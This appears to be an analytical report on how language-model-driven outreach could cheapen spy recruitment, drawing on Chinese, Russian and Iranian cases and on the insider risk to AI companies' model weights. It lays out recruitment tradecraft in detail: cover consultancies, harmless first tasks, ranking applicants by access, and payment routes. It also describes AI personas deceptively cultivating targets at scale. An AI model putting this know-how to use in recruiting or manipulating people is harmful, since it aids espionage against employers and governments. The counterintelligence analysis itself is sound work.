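# How cheap automated outreach changes the economics of recruiting human spies

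## How a spy is recruited, and where the effort goes

Human intelligence is information that comes from people, as opposed to satellites or intercepted messages. Some of it comes from open conversations, such as a chat with a returning traveller. This report is about the kind that comes from sources, who secretly pass on information they should not. The intelligence employees who find, recruit and run sources are called case officers, and their time has always limited how many people a service could try to recruit.

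Language models, AI systems that write and converse in ordinary language, may loosen that limit. They can read profiles, write a first message and keep up a correspondence for far less than an officer's wage. Automated outreach is the use of software to find, contact and talk with people, with hardly any human time spent on each. AI companies have their own reason to care about it, because some of their staff can access model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Whether automated outreach leads intelligence services to make many cheap approaches instead of a few costly ones depends first on which parts of recruiting take the most effort today.

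### The recruitment cycle

*An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, Burkett's 2013 article in the CIA's journal, divides the work into six steps: spotting, assessing, developing, recruiting, handling, and finally either passing the source to another officer or ending contact. Officers call the whole sequence the recruitment cycle, and their usual word for a source is "agent."

In an invented case, an engineer named Petra works on the computing clusters of a large technology company, and a foreign service wants to know how the company builds them. A case officer writes to her in the name of a consultancy that exists only as a website. The consultancy is a cover company, a fake or front business that gives a recruiter a reason to contact someone.

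Spotting means finding someone who could have what the service wants. The officer advertises for freelance analysts and searches a professional networking site, where Petra has listed her employer, job title and a project. This takes only a few days because Petra and thousands like her have already published their career details. Spotting was also easy for Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean who worked for Chinese intelligence. According to the Justice Department's *Statement of Offense*, which Yeo agreed to in 2020 as part of a guilty plea, a job advertisement for his fake consultancy drew more than 400 résumés. Yeo told investigators that nine in ten came from US military and government staff with security clearances. The networking site's algorithm also kept suggesting new contacts, which Yeo checked almost daily. Mistakes at this step, such as pursuing someone whose title overstates their access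 or whose project ended two years ago, mostly waste time.

Next the officer assesses whether Petra can reach the information and whether she might ever hand it over. Over three weeks of messages and a video call, the officer learns that she has been on the same team for six years, that a colleague got the promotion she expected, and that she has two children and a mortgage. Yeo's Chinese contacts likewise advised him to find out whether a target was unhappy at work, short of money or supporting children, and whether he and the target got on. The officer now starts to run a risk, because Petra may wonder why a consultancy cares about her mortgage. If she mentions it to her employer's security team, the consultancy's name becomes a warning sign for everyone else who has heard from it.

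Developing is the long step. The officer builds a relationship and tests it with small tasks. Petra writes a short paper on public trends in data-centre cooling, is paid promptly, and writes another. Over eight months the questions move closer to her own employer. That pace is not unusual. *What a Declassified KGB Manual Reveals About Recruiting Americans* (2026), on the trade site ClearanceJobs, describes a manual, translated by the CIA, that taught Soviet officers to build credibility with a target over months or even years. Yeo's timetable was similar. He set up the fake consultancy in about 2018, and a US Army officer at the Pentagon sent in a résumé. Yeo lived in the Washington area for about half of 2019 and met the officer several times, but did not plan to ask for classified material until November 2019. He therefore spent one to two years on one man. Many such efforts yield nothing.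 The candidate may lose interest or send in paragraphs copied from the internet.

Recruiting, in the narrow sense, is the moment when the officer asks. The officer wants documents Petra may not share, and she learns, or can no longer avoid guessing, who the client is. It may take one evening. A US presidential directive on foreign contacts, in the copy hosted by FAS (the Federation of American Scientists), describes such approaches as almost never "out-of-the-blue". It says they follow detailed planning, and that by then the target probably senses that something is dubious. The Defense Security Service's *Elicitation and Recruitment*, a pamphlet for staff of American defence contractors, has almost the same sentence, so the two count as one judgement. If Petra refuses and reports the pitch, the service loses months of work, and an officer within reach of the police can be arrested. During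 the Second World War the Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's forerunner, advised its recruiters to leave themselves a way out in case of refusal. Law enforcement officers stopped Yeo at the airport before the pitch, and the Justice Department later announced a 14-month prison sentence.

If Petra agrees, handling begins: tasking her, paying her, checking what she delivers and keeping her safe. Handling can last for years, and Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for more than 16 years. Burkett reckons that for every hour on the street, a case officer spends many more writing up the last meeting and preparing the next. Yeo, who was a source before becoming a recruiter, met one Chinese operative about 20 times and another about 25 times, all in China. Surveillance can expose both the officer and the source, and sources burn out. Some turn out to be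 fabricators, who sell invented information. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a former CIA case officer who is now a researcher at RAND, expects language models to make fabrication easier.

In all these accounts, finding people is quick and the pitch is short, while developing and handling them takes months or years. Intelligence services do not publish how their officers spend their time, so outsiders cannot divide the hours exactly.

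Some sources volunteer, skipping the early steps of recruitment. Aldrich Ames, who did more damage than almost any other CIA officer, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 and offered to sell secrets. Mulligan writes that many of the most valuable sources began this way, although most people who walk in are fabricators, plants from the other side, or disturbed. Cheaper outreach affects the recruitment of people who would never have thought of spying until somebody wrote to them, but it does not directly produce more volunteers like Ames.

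### Why people agree, and why the first request is harmless

Case officers usually explain spying with four motives: money, ideology, compromise (blackmail, or trouble from which the service offers a way out) and ego. Most officers think of money first, and Burkett cites a study of 104 Americans caught spying between 1947 and 1989 that seems to support them. In the earlier decades, 47 per cent of the spies gave money as their motive, and 74 per cent of those exposed in the 1980s did. But the study covers only spies who were caught, and it relies on the motives they gave. Spies who work from conviction may be better at staying hidden. Montes took no salary from Cuba, and Kim Philby, who rose high in British intelligence, worked for Moscow for nearly three decades without pay.

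Compromise matters less than films suggest. CIA trainers discourage it, Burkett writes, because people forced into spying are resentful and do just enough to avoid punishment. Ego covers both the wish to feel important and the wish for revenge, as with an officer passed over for promotion. Payne and Mienie (2023) treat grievance as a separate motive, citing the Soviet colonel Oleg Penkovsky, who believed he had been cheated of a promotion. Burkett lists Penkovsky under ideology.

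The man who fits under two headings illustrates Burkett's complaint about the whole scheme, but Ames is a better example. He wanted $50,000 to avoid bankruptcy and meant to deal with the KGB only once. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's counterintelligence chief at the embassy, paid him, made no threats and talked about how to keep him safe. Ames then wrote down the names of nearly all the CIA's sources in the Soviet Union. Money explains why he first went to the KGB, but it does much less to explain why he gave up those names.

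Burkett prefers six principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini: reciprocation, authority, scarcity, commitment and consistency, liking, and social proof (people do what they see others doing). Two of them explain most of what happens to Petra. People feel they owe something to anyone who has done them a favour, and people who have agreed to something small tend to keep agreeing because they want to be consistent. Burkett's classic example of a first request is the internal telephone directory. It has little value in itself, but whoever hands it over has shared something non-public, and the next request seems like more of the same. Burkett stresses that recruitment need not involve blackmail.

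Paying for a harmless first task also has an innocent explanation, since consultancies do pay for reports. The officer learns whether the candidate delivers, and how the candidate reacts when a question goes slightly too far. The candidate has almost nothing to report, because nobody has yet done anything wrong. In October 2004 Glenn Shriver, a young American in Shanghai, answered an advertisement for papers on politics. A woman who called herself Amanda met him several times and paid him $120 for a paper on US-China relations, according to the court record quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Mr. Wu and Mr. Tang*. She contacted him again a few months later, and Chinese intelligence then steered him towards a career in the State Department. He failed the entrance examination twice but still received $30,000, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Shriver Case Highlights Traditional Chinese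 Espionage*. That was 250 times the first fee, paid to a man who still had no secrets to sell, and it shows how far ahead a patient intelligence service may plan.

### Contacts, consultants and sources

Petra passes through three conditions on the way, and it pays to keep them apart.

At first she is an unwitting contact, talking to someone without knowing what that person wants. The Defense Security Service calls the method elicitation, the use of ordinary conversation to draw out information. It warns in a pamphlet that people reveal information out of politeness, out of pride in their work, or because they cannot resist correcting a mistake.

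Once she writes reports for money, she is a paid consultant who believes, or finds it convenient to believe, that her client is a business. Contracts and confidentiality agreements can help her believe this. The operators of 13 fake consulting websites, which the Justice Department seized in June 2026, had used such documents to look legitimate. She may already be breaking her employer's rules, and sometimes the law. New Zealand's security service, NZSIS, observes in its *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin* that by the time such people realise whom they are dealing with, they have often already shared information they otherwise would not have. *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, from the security agencies of the English-speaking Five Eyes countries, describes the same path from job advertisement to paid report.

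A witting source knows that the information is going to a foreign intelligence service and supplies it anyway. In practice, this can be hard to distinguish from paid consulting. One of the Americans who wrote reports for Yeo was a State Department employee. He was paid $1,000 or $2,000 for a report on a serving member of the US cabinet, and he worried that he would lose his pension if he were discovered. He knew that he was doing something forbidden, but Yeo had told him, like the others, that the reports were for clients in Asia.

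The Justice Department still counts these unwitting consultants as "successfully recruited", so a figure for a service's recruits means little unless we know whether it includes them. The distinction may not matter much to the service, since a consultant with good access and no suspicions can reveal more than a witting source who knows little.

### Three costs that software might cut

Before making the pitch, a recruiter finds people, contacts them, and talks with them for weeks or months. Software could make each step cheaper, but by very different amounts.

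A language model can find potential recruits by reading thousands of profiles, posts and papers and ranking the people behind them by likely access and signs of discontent. This saves only a modest amount of effort, because networking sites had already made the search very easy for Yeo in 2018. He still had to sort the 400 résumés by hand.

A language model can make first contact under a persona (an invented or borrowed identity), writing to each person in their own language about their own work. An officer who once had to choose between sending a few careful letters and many crude ones can now send many careful ones.

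Conversation takes up most of the hours, so automating it would save the most. *The Digital Case Officer*, a 2025 report by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), forecasts that a language model could keep up a friendly correspondence with hundreds of people at once, for months, and forget nothing that any of them said. SCSP is an American policy group, and the report urges US intelligence to adopt such tools. A language model wrote the report's opening story, a fictional account of an officer and her AI system in 2028. The report is also inconsistent about what software can do. One passage describes software talking its way into relationships that yield secrets, but another says an algorithm cannot win the trust that leads someone to betray their country. For legal and ethical reasons, SCSP wants a human to make the final decision to recruit, but a less scrupulous service could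 leave the human out.

Mulligan thinks AI models already rival people at persuasion in specific, bounded settings, but changing someone's opinion in an experiment is very different from persuading them to commit a crime. In Engelsberg Ideas' *The art of agent-running*, the former intelligence officer Jerry O'Shea remembers praying with a source in a country that did not allow religion. Yeo, too, travelled to meet the most promising recruit in person, although messages would have been cheaper and much safer. If written conversation can do only the early part of developing a source, a service with the best software will save months on each candidate but still need an officer for the rest.

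### What "more espionage" could mean

Cheaper outreach could change how many people an intelligence service approaches, who they are, how many of them it recruits, and how much their employers and governments lose. These can change independently, so the question "Does AI make espionage cheaper?" is too vague to answer.

The number of people a service recruits depends on how many it approaches and on its conversion rates, the share of people at each step who go on to the next. In an example with invented figures, an officer carefully picks 200 people. One in ten replies, one in five of those takes a paid task, and one in four of those becomes a witting source, so the officer ends up with one source. If software writes to 20,000 people and the rates hold, the service gets 100 sources, more than it may have officers to handle. But if those people are less well chosen and warier, and each rate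 drops to a fifth of what it was, the service gets 0.8 of a source, slightly less than the officer got from 200 approaches. A hundredfold increase in outreach makes up for a fivefold drop in two of the rates, but not in all three.

Who gets approached can change even if the totals do not. An officer who can pursue only a few candidates a year picks senior people with obvious access. When approaching each candidate takes almost no effort, it also becomes worthwhile to message junior engineers, contractors and people who recently left the company, many of whom have never had a security briefing.

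The number of recruits is an especially poor guide to losses. A hundred paid consultants who summarise published research do their employers little harm, but one administrator who can copy model weights may give away a company's most valuable asset. Losses can also grow without any recruits, because an unwitting contact who chats for a month about which team runs which system may have told a hostile service where to aim its hackers.

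## What the record of online recruitment by China shows

Chinese intelligence services were contacting thousands of foreigners online years before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made capable language models widely available. Human recruiters wrote the messages, mostly from fake profiles on the professional networking site LinkedIn. The number of people they reached and the number who became sources are the baseline for judging what AI adds.

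### How many people heard from a fake recruiter

In December 2017 the BfV, Germany's domestic intelligence service, announced that Chinese intelligence services had used fake profiles to contact at least 10,000 Germans. *LinkedIn Is China's Newest Espionage Tool, German Spies Warn* (Meyer, 2017) listed some of the personas the agency had exposed, including the headhunters Rachel Li and Allen Liu and a think-tank manager called Laeticia Chen. DW noted that many of the profiles showed stylish young professionals. The BfV found nearly the same routine each time. A supposed scholar or headhunter wrote to someone with an interesting profile, made an enticing offer and eventually invited the person to China, where the intelligence-gathering began.

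According to Stol.it's *Massive Spionage Chinas über soziale Netzwerke*, a BfV project group that studied social networks between January and October 2017 found attempts to contact more than 10,000 German citizens. Some of these may have been requests that nobody opened. If all the attempts were made in those ten months, recruiters tried to contact about 1,000 Germans a month. The rate was lower if the group also counted earlier attempts. The BfV assumed it had missed many more attempts.

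The newspaper Le Figaro published the French figures in October 2018, days after the intelligence agencies sent a report to the government. About 4,000 people were targets, 1,700 of them in state institutions, and the agencies counted several hundred as compromised, according to Bloomberg's *French Are Target of Widespread Spying by Chinese, Figaro Says*. Those compromised included people who signed consulting contracts or sat through fake job interviews and gave away classified information or company secrets in the process, according to ClearanceJobs' *China sucks secrets out of France via LinkedIn* (2018). One person began collaborating in return for a free diving holiday in Southeast Asia.

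Britain's count is the largest. TRT World's *The inside 'job'* reports that, according to MI5, the domestic security service, recruiters have approached more than 20,000 people in the UK on LinkedIn in recent years. MI5 said the aim was to steal industrial or technological secrets, so private companies have been targets for some time.

American officials have been vaguer about the scale. William Evanina, then the head of US counterintelligence, said in 2018 that Chinese operatives were contacting thousands of people at a time on LinkedIn. A year later the activity had not dropped, but Evanina declined to give statistics, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *How China uses LinkedIn to recruit spies abroad*.

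The three European counts total about 34,000 people, over periods that nobody has defined precisely. The figures are the agencies' own claims, and Beijing rejects them. In 2017 a foreign ministry spokesman, Lu Kang, told German government departments to "speak and act more responsibly".

### What followed when someone answered

Court papers show what recruiters did after a target replied. Kevin Mallory, a former CIA case officer who speaks Mandarin, had gone years without a steady job. *How a $230,000 debt and a LinkedIn message led an ex-CIA officer* (Dilanian, 2019) reports that in early 2017 he was about $230,000 in debt and more than $12,000 behind on his mortgage. That February a Chinese recruiter contacted him online, interviewed him by phone over several days and introduced him to a client, who went by the name Michael Yang and said he worked for a Shanghai think tank. *Criminal Complaint*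 (Green, 2017), the FBI affidavit in the case, describes what followed. Mallory flew to Shanghai in March and came away with $10,000. He returned in April and received another $15,000 and a phone adapted for secret messages. On his way home, customs officers in Chicago found an undeclared $16,500 in his hand luggage. Despite that search, he was sending documents in early May.

The trial established that he had prepared at least five classified documents to send and that at least two got through, according to the Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Sentenced to Prison for Espionage*. One of the five contained details that could identify people who had secretly helped the United States. A judge sentenced him to 20 years in May 2019, after setting aside two counts of delivering secrets because prosecutors had brought them in the wrong district.

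Mallory handed over his first secrets about three months after the first message, whereas Yeo spent one to two years on a single Army officer without ever asking him for anything classified. Yang's charm probably had little to do with the difference. Mallory told investigators that he had quickly concluded Yang was an intelligence officer, but he continued dealing with him. In one message he wrote that his object was "to be paid". Like people who walk into embassies to offer secrets, he needed very little persuading, but he might never have made the first approach. Sending more messages is a good way to find people like him.

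He was also a poor long-term prospect. His clearance had ended in 2012, so he had to ask former colleagues for help reaching the right part of their agency. They became suspicious and told the CIA.

Jun Wei Yeo's fake job advert, the best-known part of his case, drew 400 résumés, but only one of the three Americans described in his Justice Department plea came through it. Yeo found the other two on the networking site. The first, in about 2015, was a civilian working on the F-35B fighter, who told Yeo he had money troubles, wrote a report, and explained the geopolitical implications of Japan's purchase of the aircraft. The Army officer who answered the advert wrote about how an American withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China, and Yeo sent at least $2,000 for the report to the officer's wife's bank account. Nothing in the plea suggests that any of the three handed over a classified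 document. Yeo's instructions from China covered the US Commerce Department, the trade war and artificial intelligence, and sometimes all his contacts there sent him the same question. A service that asks several paid writers the same question can compare their answers, which gives it some protection against fabrication.

Korbein Schultz was much better placed than Mallory. He was a serving Army intelligence analyst who had just received a top-secret clearance when a stranger posing as a client from a geopolitical consulting firm contacted him on a freelance work platform. Between May 2022 and his arrest in March 2024, Schultz sent this client at least 92 sensitive military documents for about $42,000, the Justice Department said when a judge sentenced him to seven years in April 2025. That is roughly $460 a document. The client first wanted analyses of American military planning, then technical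 manuals, then more highly classified material.

The material Schultz sent was restricted but unclassified, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Army Intelligence Analyst Pleads Guilty to Charges of Conspiracy*. It included manuals on the F-22 fighter and intercontinental missiles, and a paper on what the war in Ukraine had taught the Army about defending Taiwan. Schultz suspected that the client worked for the Chinese government. He and the client also discussed bringing in a friend of his, an analyst at US Indo-Pacific Command with better access, and agreed to proceed slowly. A source inside an organisation can spot and assess potential recruits in ways that an outsider could not from a profile.

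The most recent case shows that part of the work happens offline. On 30 October 2026 a court sentenced Liren Lai and Yuance Chen to 30 months each, according to the Justice Department's *Two Men Sentenced for Acting as Agents of the People’s Republic* (2026). They had worked since at least May 2021 for the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. In January 2022 they arranged a dead drop, a hand-over in which the two sides never meet, to pay for information the ministry had already received. While Lai and Chen were in China, people in the United States left a backpack with about $10,000 in a locker at a recreation centre in Livermore, California. This one payment took two organisers and at least two more people on the spot. Chen also gathered information on military bases, and both men helped with efforts to recruit service members. The FBI arrested them in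 Texas and Oregon in June 2025.

The recruiters in these cases were interested in the Americans because of their government or military work. An AI company's position is closer to that of GE Aviation. A GE Aviation engineer began a relationship on LinkedIn with Yanjun Xu, whom US prosecutors charged in 2018 and described as a Chinese intelligence officer.

The fees in all these cases were low. Schultz's came to about $1,900 a month, and Yeo's writers received one or two thousand dollars a report. Yeo's seven months in Washington and his 44 or so meetings in China very likely cost more than everything he bought. If that is typical, a service that wants cheaper sources can save more on the recruiter's time than on the source's pay.

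### Adverts in place of messages

On 3 June 2026 the domestic security services of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, their first joint bulletin of this kind. They attributed the campaign to China's military intelligence services. Lai and Chen worked for the civilian ministry, so at least two arms of the Chinese state recruit in similar ways.

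The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* reports that recruiters used to write to targets on LinkedIn but now increasingly post adverts and wait for replies. It mentions thousands of adverts. The agencies' bulletin contains neither the comparison nor the total. Yeo was already recruiting through adverts in 2018, on instructions from a Chinese operative, so the agencies' point is mainly about scale.

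The Five Eyes agencies describe the method in five steps. Recruiters advertise for foreign-policy or defence analysts on LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork, in the name of a consultancy, think tank or personnel firm that claims to be outside China. They rank the CVs by how likely each applicant is to have access to sensitive information. They interview some applicants online, asking about their government contacts or, for military staff, their unit, home base or ship. Next they ask for a trial report on a subject such as China's foreign relations or international trade. They then say that the client needs more privileged information, and at some point they move the conversation to an encrypted messaging app.

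Recruiters pay from a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report and offer more for more sensitive material. They send the money through services such as PayPal, Wise and Western Union, or in cryptocurrency, so nobody has to drop off cash. The payment often comes from the account of someone the writer has never met.

When a recruiter posts an advert, the candidates carry out the first two steps of the recruitment cycle themselves. They find the recruiter, send a career history and say that they would like paid work. An advert also removes a moment of danger, because someone who gets an unexpected message may wonder why a stranger is interested, while an applicant expects a reply and questions about experience. The drawback is that the recruiter can choose only among people who apply, so an advert is not much use to a service that wants one particular engineer.

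The agencies think that people without access to secrets are also targets, including academics, journalists, freelance writers and think-tank staff. Unclassified details can be worth buying because an intelligence service can combine them with better reporting from elsewhere. This makes a broad search more worthwhile, since even a weak candidate may supply a useful detail.

Canada's edition of the Five Eyes bulletin adds that recruiters may never reveal whom they work for, so that the recruit can plausibly deny having known. It also lists warning signs. Some come from careless work, such as spelling mistakes, broken links and a young face beside a senior title, and a recruiter with better tools can fix those. Others come from what the recruiter wants, such as offers of higher pay for non-public information or an interest in the applicant's own contacts, and are much harder to remove.

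On 10 June 2026, a week after the bulletin, the FBI seized the 13 fake consulting websites, the first of which had appeared in November 2023. According to the Justice Department, the operators also used smaller job boards, including Hubstaff Talent and Wellfound, and advertised posts such as "Senior Analyst". They concealed their identities with invented people, stolen identities and AI-generated photographs. The affidavit alleges bribery of current and former officials, identity theft and money laundering. The operators have denied that any foreign government was involved. The companies had persuaded US officials to sell information, according to prosecutors (Defense One, *China used websites to target security-clearance holders, officials say*, 2026), but the Justice Department's announcement did not include the number of applicants or recruits.

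Reuters had also reported in March 2025 on a similar network aimed at federal employees who had just lost their jobs, according to the Kyabram Free Press' *FBI seizes websites tied to alleged China intelligence*. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, found dozens of such domains that year. Websites are cheap to replace, so seizing them probably does more to warn applicants than to stop the recruiters.

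Direct messages have continued alongside the adverts. In November 2025 MI5 warned Parliament that Chinese intelligence was trying to reach lawmakers through LinkedIn. Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, said MI5 had identified two profiles operated for the Ministry of State Security, according to a BBC story reposted by The Greek Courier (2026). The Chinese embassy in London denied the accusation. In March 2026 an anonymous European security source told AFP about another operation, against dozens of staff at NATO and EU bodies (*China used fake LinkedIn profiles to spy on NATO, EU*, 2026). Its busiest persona was "Kevin Zhang", head of a fictitious Hong Kong firm, Oriental Consulting. Recruits from France, Belgium and Britain earned hundreds or thousands of dollars.

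As far as the public knows, these operations are far smaller than those behind the German and British counts. A careful service targeting a parliament or an alliance headquarters would approach a few dozen people from two profiles, while the fake consultancies look for anyone with information to sell. A laboratory's staff could encounter either kind of operation.

A fake recruiter's message can also be an attempt to steal the recipient's files. *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists*, from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), describes offers from two supposed consultancies to ICIJ reporters who had published an investigation of China's repression abroad. An offer from a "William Harrison" promised $300 an article plus bonuses, and on WhatsApp the sender's details showed a Hong Kong number and a different name. An offer from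 a "Gregory Thompson" ended with a link to a document that needed "professional insights". The link resembled those that Chinese state-backed hackers had sent to activists and Taiwanese officials to steal their files. If the resemblance was no accident, the Thompson offer was spear phishing, a deceptive message tailored to one recipient, and a reporter with no interest in the job could still have done damage by opening the document.

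China's foreign ministry called the June 2026 allegations "entirely fabricated" and described the Five Eyes as the world's largest intelligence network. The court cases depend less on the agencies' word than the agencies' counts do. Yeo and Schultz pleaded guilty, a jury convicted Mallory, and the FBI recovered Mallory's messages from the phone Yang had given him.

### Known cases divided by known approaches

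In 2019, John Demers, who then ran the Justice Department's National Security Division, said he did not know exactly how many Americans China must approach to turn one, but called the number "significantly high" (KPBS, *People Are Looking At Your LinkedIn Profile. They Might Be Chinese Spies*, 2019). The public record allows a rough estimate, with some assumptions.

Only the French figures include both the number of people targeted and the number who gave something away. If "several hundred" means between 200 and 400, then 5 to 10 per cent of the 4,000 targets gave something away. For the United States, there are cases but no total for the number of people approached. Suppose that recruiters approached as many Americans as Britons, 20,000, which is probably too few for a larger country with more secrets. Six Americans in the cases described here became involved after being contacted online: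 Mallory, Schultz, Yeo's three writers and the GE engineer. Only Mallory and Schultz clearly sent restricted documents to someone they believed or suspected was working for China.

| What counts as a success | Successes | People approached | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| French agencies judged the person compromised | 200–400 | 4,000 | 5–10% |
| American became involved after online contact | 6 | 20,000 (assumed) | 0.03% |
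| American sent restricted documents, suspecting China | 2 | 20,000 (assumed) | 0.01% |
| Applicant to Yeo's advert wrote him a report | at least 1 | just over 400 applicants | about 0.25% |

Other prosecutions exist, but even twelve cases instead of six would leave the American rate below one in a thousand. The French rate is at least 150 times higher than either American figure. French people are presumably not that much easier to recruit, so most of the gap must come from differences in what each side counted.

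The rates define success differently. A French official who talked too freely in a fake job interview counts as compromised, but an American who did the same would appear in court records only if prosecutors brought a case. The rates also differ in whom they count as approached, which can mean that a fake profile sent the person a request, that the person accepted it, or that the two exchanged messages. The German count included mere attempts. The French agencies may have counted only people whose contacts they had examined, and in that case their 4,000 had already responded in some way, while many of the 10,000 Germans had not. People who apply to an advert have responded by definition, so Yeo's rate is more comparable to the French rate than to the American ones. His rate is a minimum because his plea describes only examples.

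Court records also leave out some recruits. Demers pointed to investigations that had not led to charges and to spies whom the United States had not discovered. The Five Eyes agencies mention people who lost their jobs or clearances, which can happen without a trial. An employer who finds an engineer writing for a fake consultancy may prefer to end the matter quietly. Cases can also take years. Schultz was sentenced nearly three years after he first dealt with his client, and Lai and Chen more than five years after they began their work. Most recruits from the advert campaigns of 2025 and 2026 have not had time to appear in court.

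All this makes the American rates look like a floor, with the truth somewhere higher. But agencies miss approaches as well as recruits, and missed approaches push the other way. The correction is:

true rate = observed rate × (share of approaches that agencies know about ÷ share of recruits who end up in a public case)

If agencies know about half the approaches but only one recruit in 20 becomes a public case, the true rate is ten times the observed one, so an observed rate of 0.01 per cent means a true rate of 0.1 per cent. If they know about only one approach in 100, and one recruit in 20 still becomes public, the true rate is 0.002 per cent, and the observed rate is no longer a lower bound. The first situation seems more likely for LinkedIn messages, because a single exposed profile can lead investigators to everyone it contacted, while a recruit stays hidden until somebody makes a mistake.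 This argument is weaker for adverts, because nobody keeps a list of the people who read one and did not respond.

An assessor can still use these numbers, as long as the rate matches the type of loss being assessed. A reasonable starting estimate is that a few in a hundred of the people who engage with a recruiter will let something slip or write a paid report. For knowingly sending restricted documents, the starting estimate is nearer one in 10,000 of the people approached, and it could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

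If finding one person and sending one message took a recruiter ten minutes, all 20,000 British approaches took about 3,300 hours, or two years of one person's work. Automating that would save a large intelligence service almost nothing. But if one person in ten answered, and each correspondence took 20 hours, the recruiters spent another 40,000 hours on the replies, or more than 20 years of one person's work. The reply rate and the hours per correspondence are guesses, but unless they are far off, the correspondence took much more time than the first messages.

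## Paid strangers: Russian and Iranian recruitment by messaging app

Chinese recruiters probably spent most of their time on correspondence. Russian and Iranian services have found tasks that require much less of it. They advertise or send messages on Telegram, a messaging app, offering strangers money for a small errand and, if it goes well, more money for something worse. Telegram suits them because it combines public channels, which can reach any number of subscribers, with private encrypted chats that either side can delete for both. These campaigns come closest to a real test of mass, low-cost recruitment.

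### Russia's errands

After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, European governments expelled hundreds of Russian intelligence officers. *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026) reports that Moscow has since outsourced much of their work. Jan Paďourek, a former deputy head of Czech foreign intelligence, says in it that recruiters usually use Telegram channels to find people in personal difficulty, or known criminals, and offer them well-paid jobs that start with something simple. Moscow denies the accusations.

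The fullest count comes from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute, and the think tank GLOBSEC. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) lists 151 incidents of sabotage, arson and similar acts in Europe between February 2022 and February 2026, and 172 people who took part. About 95 per cent of them had no formal tie to Russian intelligence, and nearly all did it for money. Payments started very small and were higher for more serious tasks. About half of the 172 travelled to the target country for the job and left straight afterwards, most for a few hundred euros.

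Only 25 of the 172 were 21 or younger, the youngest being 16, although teenagers on Telegram get most of the press coverage. The largest group came from former Soviet states. They were mostly Ukrainians in their thirties to fifties, many of them refugees, unemployed or in debt. Those from Russian-occupied areas often heard from someone they had known before the war who now worked for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Recruiters also found people through TikTok, prisons and the recruits' own friends. Russia uses some recruits more than once. One of the three Ukrainians who blew up a railway line in eastern Poland in November 2025 had earlier taken part in a failed bomb attack on a factory in Ukraine.

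The best-documented case began on 23 June 2023, when Dylan Earl, a young cocaine dealer from Leicester, joined a Telegram chat with 47 other members. It belonged to Wagner, a Russian mercenary company that the Kremlin was then bringing under its direct control. According to the judge's remarks in the Central Criminal Court's *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (2025), two accounts, Privet Bot and Lucky Strike, soon offered him money for "missions". His first completed mission was a fire at an east London warehouse whose tenants shipped goods to Ukraine, including Starlink satellite equipment.

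Earl offered the job to an online contact, Jake Reeves, who passed it to a friend, Nii Mensah. Mensah brought in two more men, one of whom found a driver. On the night of 20 March 2024 they set the building alight with petrol while Mensah streamed the fire to Earl's phone. The fire cost about £1.3 million, and nobody was hurt. None of the men Earl had hired knew at the time that the job came from Russia.

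The Russians thought the work clumsy and apparently refused to pay the full fee. Earl told a psychiatrist that he had received €5,000 in cryptocurrency. Reeves had expected £8,000 and Mensah £20,000, and the judge saw no evidence that Mensah was ever paid. Earl's contacts then directed him to a Mayfair restaurant and wine shop belonging to a Russian dissident, and he and Reeves discussed burning them, bombing them and kidnapping the owner. Police arrested Earl on 10 April, three weeks after the fire. In October 2025 the judge sentenced him to 17 years in custody, two of them for dealing cocaine, and six more on licence. Five other men received between 8 and 13 years.

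ICCT puts Earl's group among the 26 "believers" in its data, people with a clear pro-Kremlin stance. The judge thought Earl's talk of supporting Russia might have been role play and his main motive was greed. In either case, Earl sought out Wagner himself, as volunteers have long approached embassies, and a Telegram chat made that much easier.

A second London case was very similar, although the judge did not link it to any state. In May 2025 Roman Lavrynovych, a 21-year-old Ukrainian who sometimes could not afford enough food, set fire to a car and two houses. Keir Starmer, who was then Britain's prime minister, had previously owned the car and still owned one of the houses. Lavrynovych worked for a man he had never met and knew only as "EL", for whom he had already done small jobs. EL paid him nothing for the car fire because he had only two seconds of film as proof. According to the Central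 Criminal Court's *Sentencing Remarks R v Lavrynovych Ors* (2026), Lavrynovych neither knew nor cared whose property it was. The judge called him "a useful idiot" and sentenced him to seven years.

### Iran's net

Iran's campaign drew wide attention in September 2024, when Israel arrested Moti Maman, a 72-year-old from Ashkelon accused of talking with Iranian operatives about assassinating the prime minister. *Iran's Israeli spy network* (Crissy, 2026) lists tasks in later cases, from photographing politicians' homes and army bases to burning cars and plotting murders. Gilad Cohen, an Israeli legal reporter, said in Ynet's *Small jobs, quick cash* that the Iranians fish "not with a fishing rod but with a net".

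By October 2026 Israel had arrested nearly 100 people aged 13 to 72 over two years on suspicion of spying for Iran, according to Lior Shalev's survey of the cases for the Israeli site Mako (2026). The 13-year-old was asked to film a battery of Iron Dome, Israel's rocket-defence system. New Lines Magazine's *Dozens of Israelis Were Recruited via Telegram to Spy for Iran* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the newspaper Haaretz, reports that most of the detainees were between 18 and 27 and were paid a few hundred dollars at most. One man was told to buy a packet of cigarettes and photograph it, and another to film a hotel lobby. The cigarette photograph has no intelligence value, but it shows the recruiter that a stranger will follow an odd instruction for money.

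Pay varies more than the Haaretz summary suggests. A network of seven people received about $300,000, according to Fox News, while one soldier earned $21 and had spent a year and a half in prison by the time of the report. IBTimes UK's *At Least 60 Israelis Have Now Been Charged With Spying for Iran* reports that a 14-year-old recruited in April 2025 got about $1,170 in cryptocurrency and that prosecutors indicted him the following March.

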